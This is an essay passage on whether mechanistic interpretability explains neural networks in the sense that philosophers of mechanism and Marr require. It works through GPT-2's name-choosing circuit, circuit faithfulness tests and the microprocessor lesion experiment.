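Many things happen in a brain during a task that do not help perform it. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver gave the example of blood flow, which rises in some regions while people work on a task. People could still do the task if this rise were prevented, so Craver concluded that the extra blood flow is not a component of the mechanism. He called the relation between a component and the phenomenon constitutive relevance.

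His test for it is called mutual manipulability. A part is relevant to what the whole does if changing the part's activity changes what the whole does, and if making the whole do it changes the part's activity. For example, the roundworm *C. elegans* backs away when someone taps its head. A touch neuron is relevant to this response if disabling the neuron stops the worm from backing away and tapping the worm's head makes the neuron fire. If neither manipulation has any effect, the part is irrelevant, and if only one does, the test is inconclusive.

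Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, object that nobody can carry out the second half of the test. Craver took his idea of a manipulation from James Woodward's theory of causation, in which an experimenter testing whether X affects Y must change X in a way that can affect Y only through X. A mimosa plant, for example, folds its leaves when touched because cells at the base of the leaves release potassium, lose pressure and collapse. The folding consists of these events, so we can't change the folding first and then watch the change spread to the cells. Whatever changes the whole also changes some of the parts directly. Taken strictly, the test implies either that no part is ever relevant or that wholes and their parts cause each other, and most philosophers of mechanism accept neither.

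Craver and colleagues reply that experimenters never needed to intervene on a whole. Someone who taps a worm's head intervenes on the input to a process whose output is the worm's retreat, and the neuron comes somewhere between the two. They replace the old test with three experiments:

1. Disable the part and supply the input. The output fails or changes.
2. Stimulate the part. The output occurs.
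3. Supply the input. The part becomes active as the output occurs.

They add that the activity must match across the experiments. Tapping a worm on the head makes its touch neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but these results don't show that taps kill neurons.

Craver and colleagues present the matched experiments as evidence of constitutive relevance, not as a definition of it. In their view, a part is relevant because it lies causally between input and output, and such a part can still fail an experiment. If a surgeon removes one of a person's kidneys, the other takes over and the blood stays normal, even though both kidneys had been regulating it. Similarly, the bracket that holds a bicycle's pedals in place is part of how the bicycle works, even though no one can make the bicycle go by stimulating the bracket.

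Craver's book said that a good explanation describes all and only the relevant components. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) object that the matched experiments can't show that a part is irrelevant, because a part that fails them may be like the kidney or the bracket. They also describe an imaginary system in which a part passes all three experiments without ever carrying anything from input to output. The part responds to the input only in one set of background conditions and affects the output only in others, so it passes because each experiment happened to be run in the right conditions.

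Researchers who study networks can largely avoid the second problem by running all the experiments on the same input sentence. The first problem is harder to avoid, because a test that can add parts to an explanation but never remove them does little to narrow down thousands of candidates.

### Matching a model to the mechanism

A model of a mechanism can predict well without explaining anything. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver gives the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which modelled the paths of the planets through the night sky but didn't explain them. He also mentions a Tinkertoy machine that plays tic-tac-toe, like the one Marr was fond of. The machine's blueprint doesn't explain how people play the game.

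Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this into a requirement. A model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between its variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. Suppose a model of a cash register has a variable for the carried digit. To meet the requirement, something in the register must hold that digit, and changing it must change the next column of the sum. If the register instead looks up every total in a table, the model still predicts the totals correctly but doesn't explain how the register produces them.

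Kaplan and Craver made this demand of neuroscience, and many defenders of higher-level explanation think that it asks too much.

### How GPT-2 small picks "Mary"

The best-known circuit in a language model is a good test case. It comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by today's standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates, it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The right name's score was higher by 3.56 on average, a difference that makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

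The circuit explains only why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", not why it expects a name there. The model gave the correct name an average probability of just 49 percent, because it also gave some probability to words other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same task, reports that the model gets 79.7 percent of the study's prompts right.

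Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do most of the work, and sorted them into seven groups:

- Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it, "went".
- Duplicate-token heads are active at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on its position.
- Induction heads are also active at the second "John". They attend to "went", thanks to the previous-token heads, and send much the same signal as the duplicate-token heads.
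- Four S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") are active at the final "to". They pick up the signal from the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from both Johns.
- Three name movers attend to the names from the final "to" and copy whichever name they attend to. With the Johns suppressed, this is mostly "Mary".
- Two negative name movers do the opposite, and lower the score of the name they attend to.
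- Eight backup name movers take over the copying if someone removes the regular name movers.

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a version of activation patching. They replaced one head's contribution with its value on a sentence about three unrelated people, but only along the direct route from that head to a chosen target. They first looked for heads that directly changed the final scores, and found the name movers. Then they looked for heads that changed where the name movers attended, and so on towards the start of the sentence.

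### Testing the circuit

The heads are parts even by a demanding standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Stuart Glennan's early requirement that we be able, at least in principle, to take a part out of its mechanism and study its properties elsewhere. Wang and colleagues did something close to this. When they gave the model sequences of random words, the duplicate-token heads still attended to earlier copies of the current word. They also calculated what each name mover would write if it attended to a given name. That name was among the top five words more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

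The circuit is also organised, in that what some heads contribute depends on their place in it. The S-inhibition heads matter only because they come after the heads that detect the repeated name and before the name movers. The three name movers, which all favour "Mary", more closely resemble an aggregate, since the model roughly adds up their contributions.

The description of the activities is less complete. Wang and colleagues don't know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, or how the induction heads produce a signal about position, which induction heads weren't known for. They also left the model's layers of ordinary neurons alone in every experiment. Removing any one of these layers after the first does little harm, but removing all of them after the first leaves the model unable to do the task. The task therefore depends on something in those layers that the circuit diagram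 doesn't show. Machamer and colleagues would call the circuit a mechanism sketch, a description with some parts or activities still missing.

The matched experiments support the role given to the S-inhibition heads. When the researchers replaced these heads' signals with signals from sentences about other people, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and the preference for "Mary" shrank. On ordinary sentences, the S-inhibition heads are active as expected, with about half of their attention on the second "John". In the closest thing to a stimulation experiment, the researchers gave them false information by patching in signals from earlier heads that gave the wrong position for the first "John". This reduced the preference for "Mary" by at least 88 percent as much as replacing the S-inhibition heads' own output did. Signals that gave the right position but came from a sentence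 with a different name had less than 8 percent of that effect. The patched signals came from other sentences, so they were of a kind that the earlier heads do produce, and the matching condition seems to hold too.

The name movers, which write the answer, do much worse. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5 percent because the backup heads took over. They therefore fail the first experiment for the same reason as the kidney. The name movers are still relevant, since path patching had already shown that they have a large direct effect on the scores in an undamaged model.

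Removing the influence of the negative name movers makes the model better at the task. If a mechanism must perform a function, as Bechtel and Abrahamsen say, it is odd to count these heads as components of this one. But they clearly affect how strongly the model prefers "Mary", so they belong under the minimal definition, much as brakes belong in an explanation of a car's speed. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident because training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

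Kaplan and Craver's requirement applies to the simple procedure that Wang and colleagues claim the circuit carries out: find all the names so far, remove any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. The three steps correspond fairly well to the circuit's duplicate-token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers. But the dependencies differ slightly, because the procedure removes a name, while the model relies more on avoiding a position in the sentence.

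The procedure also fails when an extra sentence repeats the right answer. Suppose John and Mary go to the store, the next sentence is "Mary had a good day", and in the last one John gives some milk to somebody. Both names now appear twice, so the procedure removes both and outputs nothing. Wang and colleagues thought of such sentences because they knew that the model relies on detecting duplicates. With these sentences, the model predicted "John" over "Mary" 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, it did so only 0.4 percent of the time, so the extra length did not cause the errors. This is good evidence that the circuit is more than a redescription of the behaviour, although they admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without it. The model still predicted "Mary" in about three quarters of the confusing cases, and the procedure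 can't explain why.

Craver's standard of "all and only" the relevant components is close to two of the scores that Wang and colleagues reported. To test "only", they looked for a situation, for each head in the circuit, in which removing that head changes the result. They found one for every head, though removing some heads changed the result by as little as 1 percent of the original difference of 3.56. To test "all", they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. If the model performs much better than the circuit after the removal, the circuit must be missing something. The two behaved alike when the researchers removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for bad cases, they found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original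 difference.

The same percentage appears in the paper's best-known result, which is about faithfulness. With every head outside the circuit replaced by an average value, the circuit's score difference was about 3.10, or 87 percent of the whole model's. The loss is larger in terms of probability, because the ratio between two probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their scores. The circuit makes "Mary" about 22 times as probable as "John", compared with 35 times for the whole model.

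So the circuit passes the tests for real parts and real organisation, and some of its heads pass the matched experiments convincingly, but it does not include everything relevant. By the usual standards of biology it is a respectable partial explanation, and we know how much is missing more precisely than biologists usually do.

### What counts as a part of a network

GPT-2's designers divided it into attention heads before training, so Wang and colleagues had a list of candidate components to start from. Researchers studying features have no such list. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) treat any structure that serves a specific function in the system as a component, including circuits and representations spread over many neurons. This is sensible, but researchers still have to decide which of the many possible structures to test.

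A sparse autoencoder automates this choice by learning a dictionary of features, but different dictionaries can describe the same activations equally well. In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons, the activations are (1, 1) for texts about rain, (1, −1) for texts about music and (2, 0) for texts about both. One dictionary has two entries, rain and music, and describes the third kind of text as rain plus music. Another has a third entry, (2, 0), for rain and music together. Both reproduce every activation exactly. The second dictionary is longer, but it needs only one active entry at a time, so a training method that rewards sparseness may well produce it.

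The choice of dictionary affects experimental results. Suppose researchers ablate the rain feature on a text about both rain and music. With the first dictionary, the activations change from (2, 0) to (1, −1), so the rest of the network receives the activations for a text about music only. With the second dictionary, the rain entry isn't active on this text, so ablating it changes nothing. The two dictionaries lead to opposite conclusions about whether the rain feature matters here, and the mutual manipulability test gives no way to choose between them.

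Neurons avoid this problem because nobody has to learn a dictionary to find them, which is one reason the recent return to neurons matters. If Cammarata and the Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap are right that individual neurons have clearer meanings than most of the field thought, the network may already have usable parts. Researchers would still have to make some choices about how to divide it. Cammarata, for example, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, which in effect splits it into two parts. A neuron with a clear meaning may also reflect what the network is doing without contributing to it, as blood flow does in the brain. Researchers have to ablate the neuron to find out.

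Herbert Simon argued that complex systems that evolve will tend to consist of nearly independent parts. Povich and Craver retell his story of two watchmakers who keep getting interrupted. One builds each watch in a single go and loses all the work on it at each interruption. The other joins small stable pieces, built separately, and loses only the current piece. It isn't obvious that Simon's argument covers neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts all of the weights together, and an interruption loses almost no progress, because engineers can save the weights and resume later. Training may produce nearly independent parts for some other reason, but researchers shouldn't assume that it does.

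### Networks that respond to the test

The backup heads complicate more than one experiment. An engineer who removes a part from a machine to learn what it did expects the other parts to carry on as before. In GPT-2, other heads change what they do when the regular name movers are removed. Their weights stay the same, so the network hasn't repaired itself. These heads could already take over, but that ability has little effect while the regular name movers are working.

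This makes the backups different from a second kidney, which does half of the work every day. Four of the eight closely resemble name movers even in an undamaged model. Among the other four, two attend equally to both names and one seems to follow the subject of the sentence. Whether the backups belong to the mechanism depends on the phenomenon being explained. They are essential to explaining why the model completes the sentence so reliably, even with parts missing, but they matter little to explaining how the intact model completes it, because there they hardly lie between the input and the output. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of the network at random so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

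Path patching partly avoids the problem. It changes only a head's direct route to its target, so other heads never receive the altered signal and can't compensate for it. That is why the same name movers look crucial in an experiment that measures what a head contributes when the model runs normally, but dispensable in one that measures how well the model does without it.

Tests of whole circuits have a related weakness. To check that a circuit is sufficient, researchers replace everything outside it, so the parts inside that take inputs from outside now receive artificial ones. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether this could lead researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They made rivals to published circuits, including the one for "Mary", by swapping some of the components and keeping the size the same. They gave each circuit a standard faithfulness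 score, based on how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's. Then they counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on 100 new prompts.

The two measures often disagreed. With average activations as the replacements, the faithfulness score ranked the circuit with worse answers higher in 33.9 percent of comparisons between the published "Mary" circuit and an altered one. In these cases, the higher-ranked circuit matched the model's answers 6.6 percentage points less often than the other. With replacements from other real sentences, this happened in only 4.4 percent of comparisons, and the differences in matching were tiny. But researchers increasingly find circuits with automatic methods, which produce many similar candidates. For four tasks in pretrained language models, the score ranked the worse of two candidates from the same method higher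 in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of cases, even with replacements from real sentences.

Wang and colleagues' own results showed some sign of this. They compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backups, the negative name movers and a few other heads. The simpler circuit's score difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. The simpler circuit therefore scores better on faithfulness alone, although it leaves out heads that the model uses.

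Geng and colleagues blame the artificial inputs. They picked 100 cases in which the score clearly ranked the worse circuit first, and put back some of the intact model's signals outside both circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and the corrections held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about a twentieth of the available groups of connections was enough. The success rate is less surprising given that they had up to 50 tries per case, but the small restorations suggest that a circuit can depend heavily on a few outside signals. Biological mechanisms also depend on outside conditions. Bechtel and Abrahamsen note that yeast ferments sugar only when oxygen is absent, and that a good explanation has to include such conditions.

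Their measure of the better circuit also has a limitation. To count matching answers, Geng and colleagues also had to run each circuit with replacement signals taken from other sentences. A circuit that scores well on this count may still not be the mechanism the model uses. They have shown that two reasonable measures can disagree about which circuit is better, and that the choice of replacement signals often determines the ranking. Researchers who report a faithfulness score should at least say which replacements they used and whether the ranking stays the same with different ones.

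### One behaviour or the whole model

Kästner and Crook want researchers to study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by breaking them down into functions, finding where each one is carried out, and running experiments. They contrast this with the more common approach of explaining one decision at a time, for example by highlighting the words or pixels that most influenced it. Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. CLIP classifies an apple labeled "phone" as a phone. Highlighting the label as the cause doesn't explain why it affects the classification more than the apple does. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and predict.

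Other philosophers have made similar proposals. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), describes the work as decomposition, localisation and recomposition (putting the parts back together to see whether they account for the behaviour). Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), build the philosophers' standards into their definition of the field as the search for causal explanations that experiments could refute and that describe what is really in the model.

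Kästner and Crook have the most ambitious goal, which is to explain a model's entire functional structure. They argue that society needs such explanations for safety, since no one can test a system on every input it might receive. This goal is hard to reconcile with the account of mechanism that they borrow. If a worm has no overall mechanism, only mechanisms for the things it does, then the same is true of GPT-2. An explanation of the whole model would have to combine the mechanisms for its many behaviours and describe how they share parts and interfere with one another. Wang and colleagues needed 26 attention heads to explain most of one preference between two names in 15 kinds of sentence. Some of those heads, such as the induction heads, were already known for doing something else.

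## Does a circuit description explain, or only list parts?

A follower of Marr could accept everything that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 and still deny that they had explained the model's ability to complete sentences. On this view, they only listed the parts that do it. The argument has three premises:

1. To explain a cognitive capacity, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, is to say what the system computes, why it computes that, and how.
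2. A circuit description specifies which components act and what passes between them.
3. Knowing which components act and what passes between them does not tell us what the system computes, why, or how.

It follows that circuit descriptions don't explain capacities, and only catalogue their implementation.

This worry comes from both outside and inside the field. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, accuses interpretability researchers of mapping the insides of networks without a theory of which structures should do what. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, are much friendlier to the field but wonder whether counting and sorting a model's features is very different from naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact.

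The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks that circuits explain capacities has to reject a premise.

### Whether an explanation needs all three answers

Philosophers of mechanism think that describing parts and their organisation can be enough to explain a phenomenon. They explain how the heart pumps blood without a theory of what the heart computes. A defender of Marr can reply that hearts don't process information, but Marr didn't demand explanations at all three levels for everything in perception either. For example, people can match any colour with a mixture of three primary colours, and *The Philosophy and the Approach* attributes this mainly to the three types of cone cell in the human eye.

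Neural networks have similar phenomena. The invented agreement model chose "are" after "The key to the cabinets in the offices near the stations" because the copying head attended more to the three plural nouns combined than to "key". Those attention weights explain the mistake, and a theory of what grammar is for wouldn't improve the explanation.

The sceptic can answer that making verbs agree is a capacity, while a mistake is not, and most people would be unsatisfied with an account of agreement that never mentioned subjects and verbs. This is reasonable, but it makes the premise a standard for complete explanations, and very few explanations in science are complete. Showing how a model makes verbs agree explains something, even if nobody knows why the model computes agreement at all. To call circuit descriptions mere lists of parts, the sceptic needs to show that they answer none of Marr's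 questions, including "how".

### What people mean by a circuit description

Researchers use the phrase for at least four things, which are easiest to tell apart in the agreement model:

- **Labelled features.** One neuron is active on plural nouns, and another raises the score of "are".
- **A wiring diagram.** The plural neuron feeds an attention head at the last word, and the head feeds the later neuron.
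- **Roles.** The plural neuron detects a noun's number, the head carries that information to where the verb will go, and the later neuron uses it to choose the verb.
- **The organisation of the roles.** Detecting comes before carrying and carrying before choosing, and the nouns affect the verb only through what the head carries.

The field has produced many catalogues, in the form of feature lists and wiring diagrams. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes how probing, which was popular between 2016 and 2019, produced a "rich catalogue" of the information present in a network's activations. Researchers trained small classifiers to read properties such as a word's syntactic category from those activations.

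Researchers cannot simply copy roles down from the network, as they can parts. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers already know essentially everything about a network's implementation, which consists of multiplying matrices of known weights on known hardware. The file of weights is a complete list of parts, and it exists before anyone interprets the model. When researchers say that an attention head carries the subject's number to the verb, they add a hypothesis that may be false.

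*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) divides interpretability research into decomposition, description and validation. Decomposition splits the model into components, which by itself gives researchers only a list of parts. In the description stage, they propose what each component does, and in the validation stage, they test those proposals with methods such as activation patching. If the tests fail, they start again.

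### A switch made of anything

Systems made of quite different parts can have the same organisation of roles. Bechtel and Shagrir call such a pattern a design principle, and their main example is double-negative feedback, in which X inhibits Y and Y inhibits X. This pattern is common in the networks that regulate genes. The biologist John Tyson and his collaborators modelled it and found that, over a wide range of settings, it works as a switch that turns on only when the input is strong, then stays on until the input is much weaker.

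Suppose unit X is on whenever its input, minus any inhibition from unit Y, is above 1. Y is on whenever X is off, and subtracts 2 from X's input while it is on. At the start, X is off and Y is on, so the input has to rise above 3 to turn X on. X then shuts off Y and stays on until the input falls to 1. With an input of 2, X may therefore be on or off, depending on whether the input came down from above 3 or up from below 1. The pair stores information about past input, which neither unit could do alone.

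This holds whether X and Y are genes, neurons or artificial units, as long as each inhibits the other strongly enough. Bechtel and Shagrir also describe a common pattern in the brain, in which a hub region has two-way connections with two other regions. In models, this pattern is very good at synchronising activity across long distances with no delay. Bechtel and Shagrir argue that identifying such patterns is the sort of analysis Marr had in mind for the algorithmic level. Without design principles, scientists could explain a mechanism's behaviour only by writing equations for all its parts, simulating the whole mechanism and pointing to the result.

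A critic might object that two genes that inhibit each other don't represent anything, so they have no algorithm to carry out. Bechtel and Shagrir reply that molecular biologists increasingly describe such circuits as processing information. That reply is debatable for genes but easier to accept for a language model, where an experimenter can check whether a component carries information about a noun's grammatical number.

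A circuit description can explain how a model does something if it includes how the parts are organised. It should also specify which details could change without changing the behaviour. Many circuit studies do little of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate them highly for accuracy and falsifiability, but poorly for connecting their findings with one another. Most of the research focuses on individual circuits, and there are often no general principles about which circuits a network is likely to contain. It is therefore fair to criticise much of this research for only listing parts, though the criticism doesn't apply to circuit descriptions in general.

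### The microprocessor experiment

The remaining premise is that facts about components don't reveal what a system computes, or why, or how. Marr remarked that anyone who records from single elements of a conventional computer is unlikely to work out what a given element is doing. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagined a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. All those with bad displays have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

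Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out an experiment of this kind on the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another group had already removed the casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how the chip's 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

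The chip's "behaviours" were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds of each. The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play the games, so they only observed them starting up.

Engineering students already learn a good explanation of how a processor works. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that enable or disable other modules. An arithmetic unit does the sums, and registers hold the results. The arithmetic unit contains adders built from logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

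In their lesion analysis, a kind of ablation, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Some of the 186 transistors were necessary for Donkey Kong alone, so a naive researcher might call them Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording called this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to simple general-purpose parts, such as adders, that only Donkey Kong happened to need.

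For the tuning analysis, Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's change from off to on as if it were the firing of a nerve cell. They then compared how often each transistor "fired" in Space Invaders with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors fired much more often at particular brightnesses. Jonas and Kording plotted five of these, knowing that none of the five was directly related to pixel brightness.

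Jonas and Kording tried several other standard methods on the chip. One sorted the transistors into types by their connections, although physically the chip has only one type. Average activity in different regions showed brain-like rhythms, but these were only a by-product of the computation. Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its sums, but it missed the influence in the other direction when the chip ran Pitfall. When they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of the patterns followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but they don't reveal much about how the chip processes information.

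Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found interesting structure but never came close to revealing the hierarchy of instructions, modules, gates and transistors. More data wouldn't have helped, because Jonas and Kording already had all of it. They recommended that neuroscientists test their methods on chips and other systems whose workings are known.

### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment made some neuroscientists angry. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some of the audience at an early presentation loved it, and others told Jonas he was attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison between chips and brains "provocative, but misleading". He said brains have a lot of redundancy and don't separate software from hardware.

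The rules of Donkey Kong were in the game's program, not in the processor, so damaging the processor could not have revealed them. But a language model's weights store what it learned in training, so ablating a head may be more like deleting a line of the program than like breaking the machine that runs it.

But this doesn't protect researchers from finding Donkey Kong transistors. If they ablate an induction head and test the model only on sentences about Mary and John, they may wrongly conclude that the head specializes in names. The obvious precaution is to test each part on several tasks. Jonas and Kording made the related suggestion of having the chip repeat a single operation and then looking at the effects of the lesions.

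Benster gives a more constructive reply in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* An experimenter could set the voltages on a single transistor to learn how it works, do the same with a handful to discover the logic gates, and then move up to an adder. Combined with the wiring diagram, these findings might give the description an engineer would want. Jonas and Kording never tried this, because their lesions only held transistors on. Interpretability researchers can already do it with activation patching. Because patching is an intervention, Seol's complaint that it only overlays correlations on a network is mistaken, although the complaint is stronger against probing and attention maps. Benster's method requires knowing which parts to group together, and he admits that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or even whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's.

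Several people concluded that the experimenters lacked a hypothesis rather than data. Jonas and Kording themselves said they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. The neuroscientist Michael Lewicki told Communications of the ACM that data is necessary but not sufficient. He compared neuroscience to astronomy when astronomers were still recording how the planets moved without knowing why. Seol agrees that the study lacked a theory and thinks the same is true of interpretability.

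This seems right, so the experiment supports a weaker claim than the sceptic needs. Facts about the transistors and their connections were enough to build a simulation that runs the games, so those facts determine everything the chip does. But people who started without a candidate explanation didn't find one by studying them. Whether facts about components can help someone who already has candidate explanations is a separate question.

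### Working upwards from the parts

Neuroscience offers some evidence that descriptions of a system's parts can help explain how it works. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that recordings from single neurons have repeatedly pointed to the brain's algorithms. Recordings from dopamine neurons helped researchers recognise that the brain uses temporal-difference learning, in which a learner adjusts its predictions whenever things turn out better or worse than expected. Recordings from grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, gave evidence about path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

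They also describe an artificial example from Jarvis and colleagues. A small network receives three numbers. The first two are each 0 or 1, and the network has to output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network can also work out the answer from the third number alone, which is higher for one answer than for the other. If this gap is large, the network learns to use the third number and needs only two neurons in its middle layer. If the gap is small, the network learns to recognise each of the four combinations of the first two numbers, with one neuron for each.

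Both networks answer all four cases correctly, so these answers can't show which method each network uses, but examining the neurons can. Facts about components can therefore sometimes reveal how a system computes something, although it helps here that the investigators knew both methods in advance.

It is harder to find cases where someone started with the parts and discovered a function nobody had in mind. Temporal-difference learning was already a known algorithm when researchers connected it with dopamine. Whittington and Dorrell also mention a network that learned modular addition by a method quite unlike the usual ones, but its trainers had chosen the function, so only the algorithm was a surprise.

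Place cells, which fire at particular locations, can look very similar to grid cells in summaries of activity across the whole population. According to Whittington and Dorrell, studying single neurons helped researchers see that place cells serve memory, while grid cells provide a map that the animal can reuse in new places. Whittington and Dorrell concede that other analyses would have told the two apart. They also say their wider thesis is far from established, especially for vision, where scientists often don't know what the task is.

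*Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* illustrates how far an investigator can get without a hypothesis. The experimenters recorded from many neurons at once while monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They found a signal that drifts up and down as evidence accumulates and that predicts both the choice and how long it takes.

They then considered what they would have found if they had known nothing about the neurons in that area. They think standard statistical methods would still have revealed the signal, but not the class of neurons that represents it most directly, those that respond to the location of the target the monkey may choose. To find those neurons, someone would have had to guess that they existed and test for them separately. They conclude that these statistical methods can inspire hypotheses but that researchers shouldn't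 stop there.

The premise is false about "how", as long as researchers use what they find to choose between possible algorithms. It is more plausible about "what", where the counterexamples are few and disputable. It is most plausible about "why", because the reason a function suits its task usually lies outside the system.

### Marr's test and the Golden Gate Bridge

Marr asked whether a finding would let someone program a computer to do the same job, and hand detectors failed that test. The same test can be applied to a feature that Anthropic reported finding in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and when the model received a picture of the bridge. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

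The experiment showed that the feature affects what the model writes, which is more than anyone knew about the grandmother cell. A programmer could use this finding to write a rule such as "if this feature is high, bring up the bridge". But the feature still fails most of Marr's test. The label and the experiment don't help the programmer write the other half of the program, which would have to recognise the bridge in an English sentence, a Japanese sentence and a photograph. They also don't explain why a model that predicts text should keep track of the bridge in this way.

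But the test makes sense today only if a person has to write the program from the description, without copying the weights or training new ones. In the 1970s, a person who could build a machine that recognised hands would have had to understand how to recognise them. Now an engineer could train a new network on pictures of the bridge, and it would recognise the bridge without anybody understanding how. An engineer could also copy the feature's direction out of the model and have a working bridge detector, as long as the rest of Claude came with it.

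A program can produce the right output without computing it the way the model does. One line of code that searches for the words "Golden Gate Bridge" would do well on English text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to be "runnable", like pseudocode that could be turned into a real program, but they also require the intermediate steps to match the model's activations at each layer. The simple procedure for completing the sentence about Mary and John, whose steps roughly match groups of heads, meets both requirements much better than the label "Golden Gate Bridge".

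### From observations to a mechanism

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a careful account of how to move from listing a circuit's parts to explaining it. They distinguish several conclusions that researchers often confuse, using examples mostly from neuroscience, where people made the same mistakes earlier. They also warn that every conclusion depends on how researchers take their measurements.

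A method that finds interpretable neurons doesn't show that neurons are the right unit for explaining behaviour. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, scientists excluded the neurons that individually responded to a task and could still read information about it from the rest. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and checking it against larger and smaller units.

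A system can contain information that it doesn't use. Scientists can tell what category of object a person is looking at from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. In the agreement model, a probe might find the plural signal at the word "table" as well as at the last word. If researchers remove the signal at "table" and the verb stays the same, the model may not be using that copy.

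A component that affects the behaviour is causally relevant, but Hu and colleagues stress that its causal role may still be unknown. Suddenly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain immediately impairs the bird's singing, yet the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disrupts other circuits downstream, so its effects don't show what the region itself contributes. Ablations in language models are complicated by a different problem, because other components can compensate for the ablated one, as GPT-2's backup heads do, and the amount of compensation varies between inputs.

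To identify a component's role, researchers should state what operation they think it performs and predict what an intervention on it should and shouldn't change. The copying head in the agreement model might carry only the subject's grammatical number, or it might carry the noun itself. Ablation can't distinguish these possibilities, since the model would get worse at verb agreement in either case. But researchers could run the model on "The keys on the table" and patch in the head's activation from "The dogs on the table". If the head carries only number, the model's predictions should hardly change. If it carries the noun, words such as "barking" should become more likely.

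Someone can know every component's role without knowing how the roles depend on one another. Hu and colleagues studied mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons in both halves of a motor area showed activity that predicted the movement. Each half might have been maintaining this activity by itself, or the two might have needed each other. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover by the end of the wait. The best explanation is that either half can maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Silencing one of two copying heads in a language model, and then both, would show whether each can compensate for the loss of the other.

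Finally, Hu and colleagues suggest checking what stays the same when the network changes. They cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes, even though different components carried it out. This is the best evidence they offer that some circuit research has found design principles in Bechtel and Shagrir's sense. If only the algorithm is stable, the list of heads in one model is the least informative part of the result.

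Most of these steps can be applied to any one behaviour, in any order, and a single study may complete only one or two. Together, they would turn a set of labelled parts into a good explanation of how the network computes a function. Hu and colleagues do not include a step for finding out why the network computes that function rather than another.

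## Finding the algorithm: how networks add

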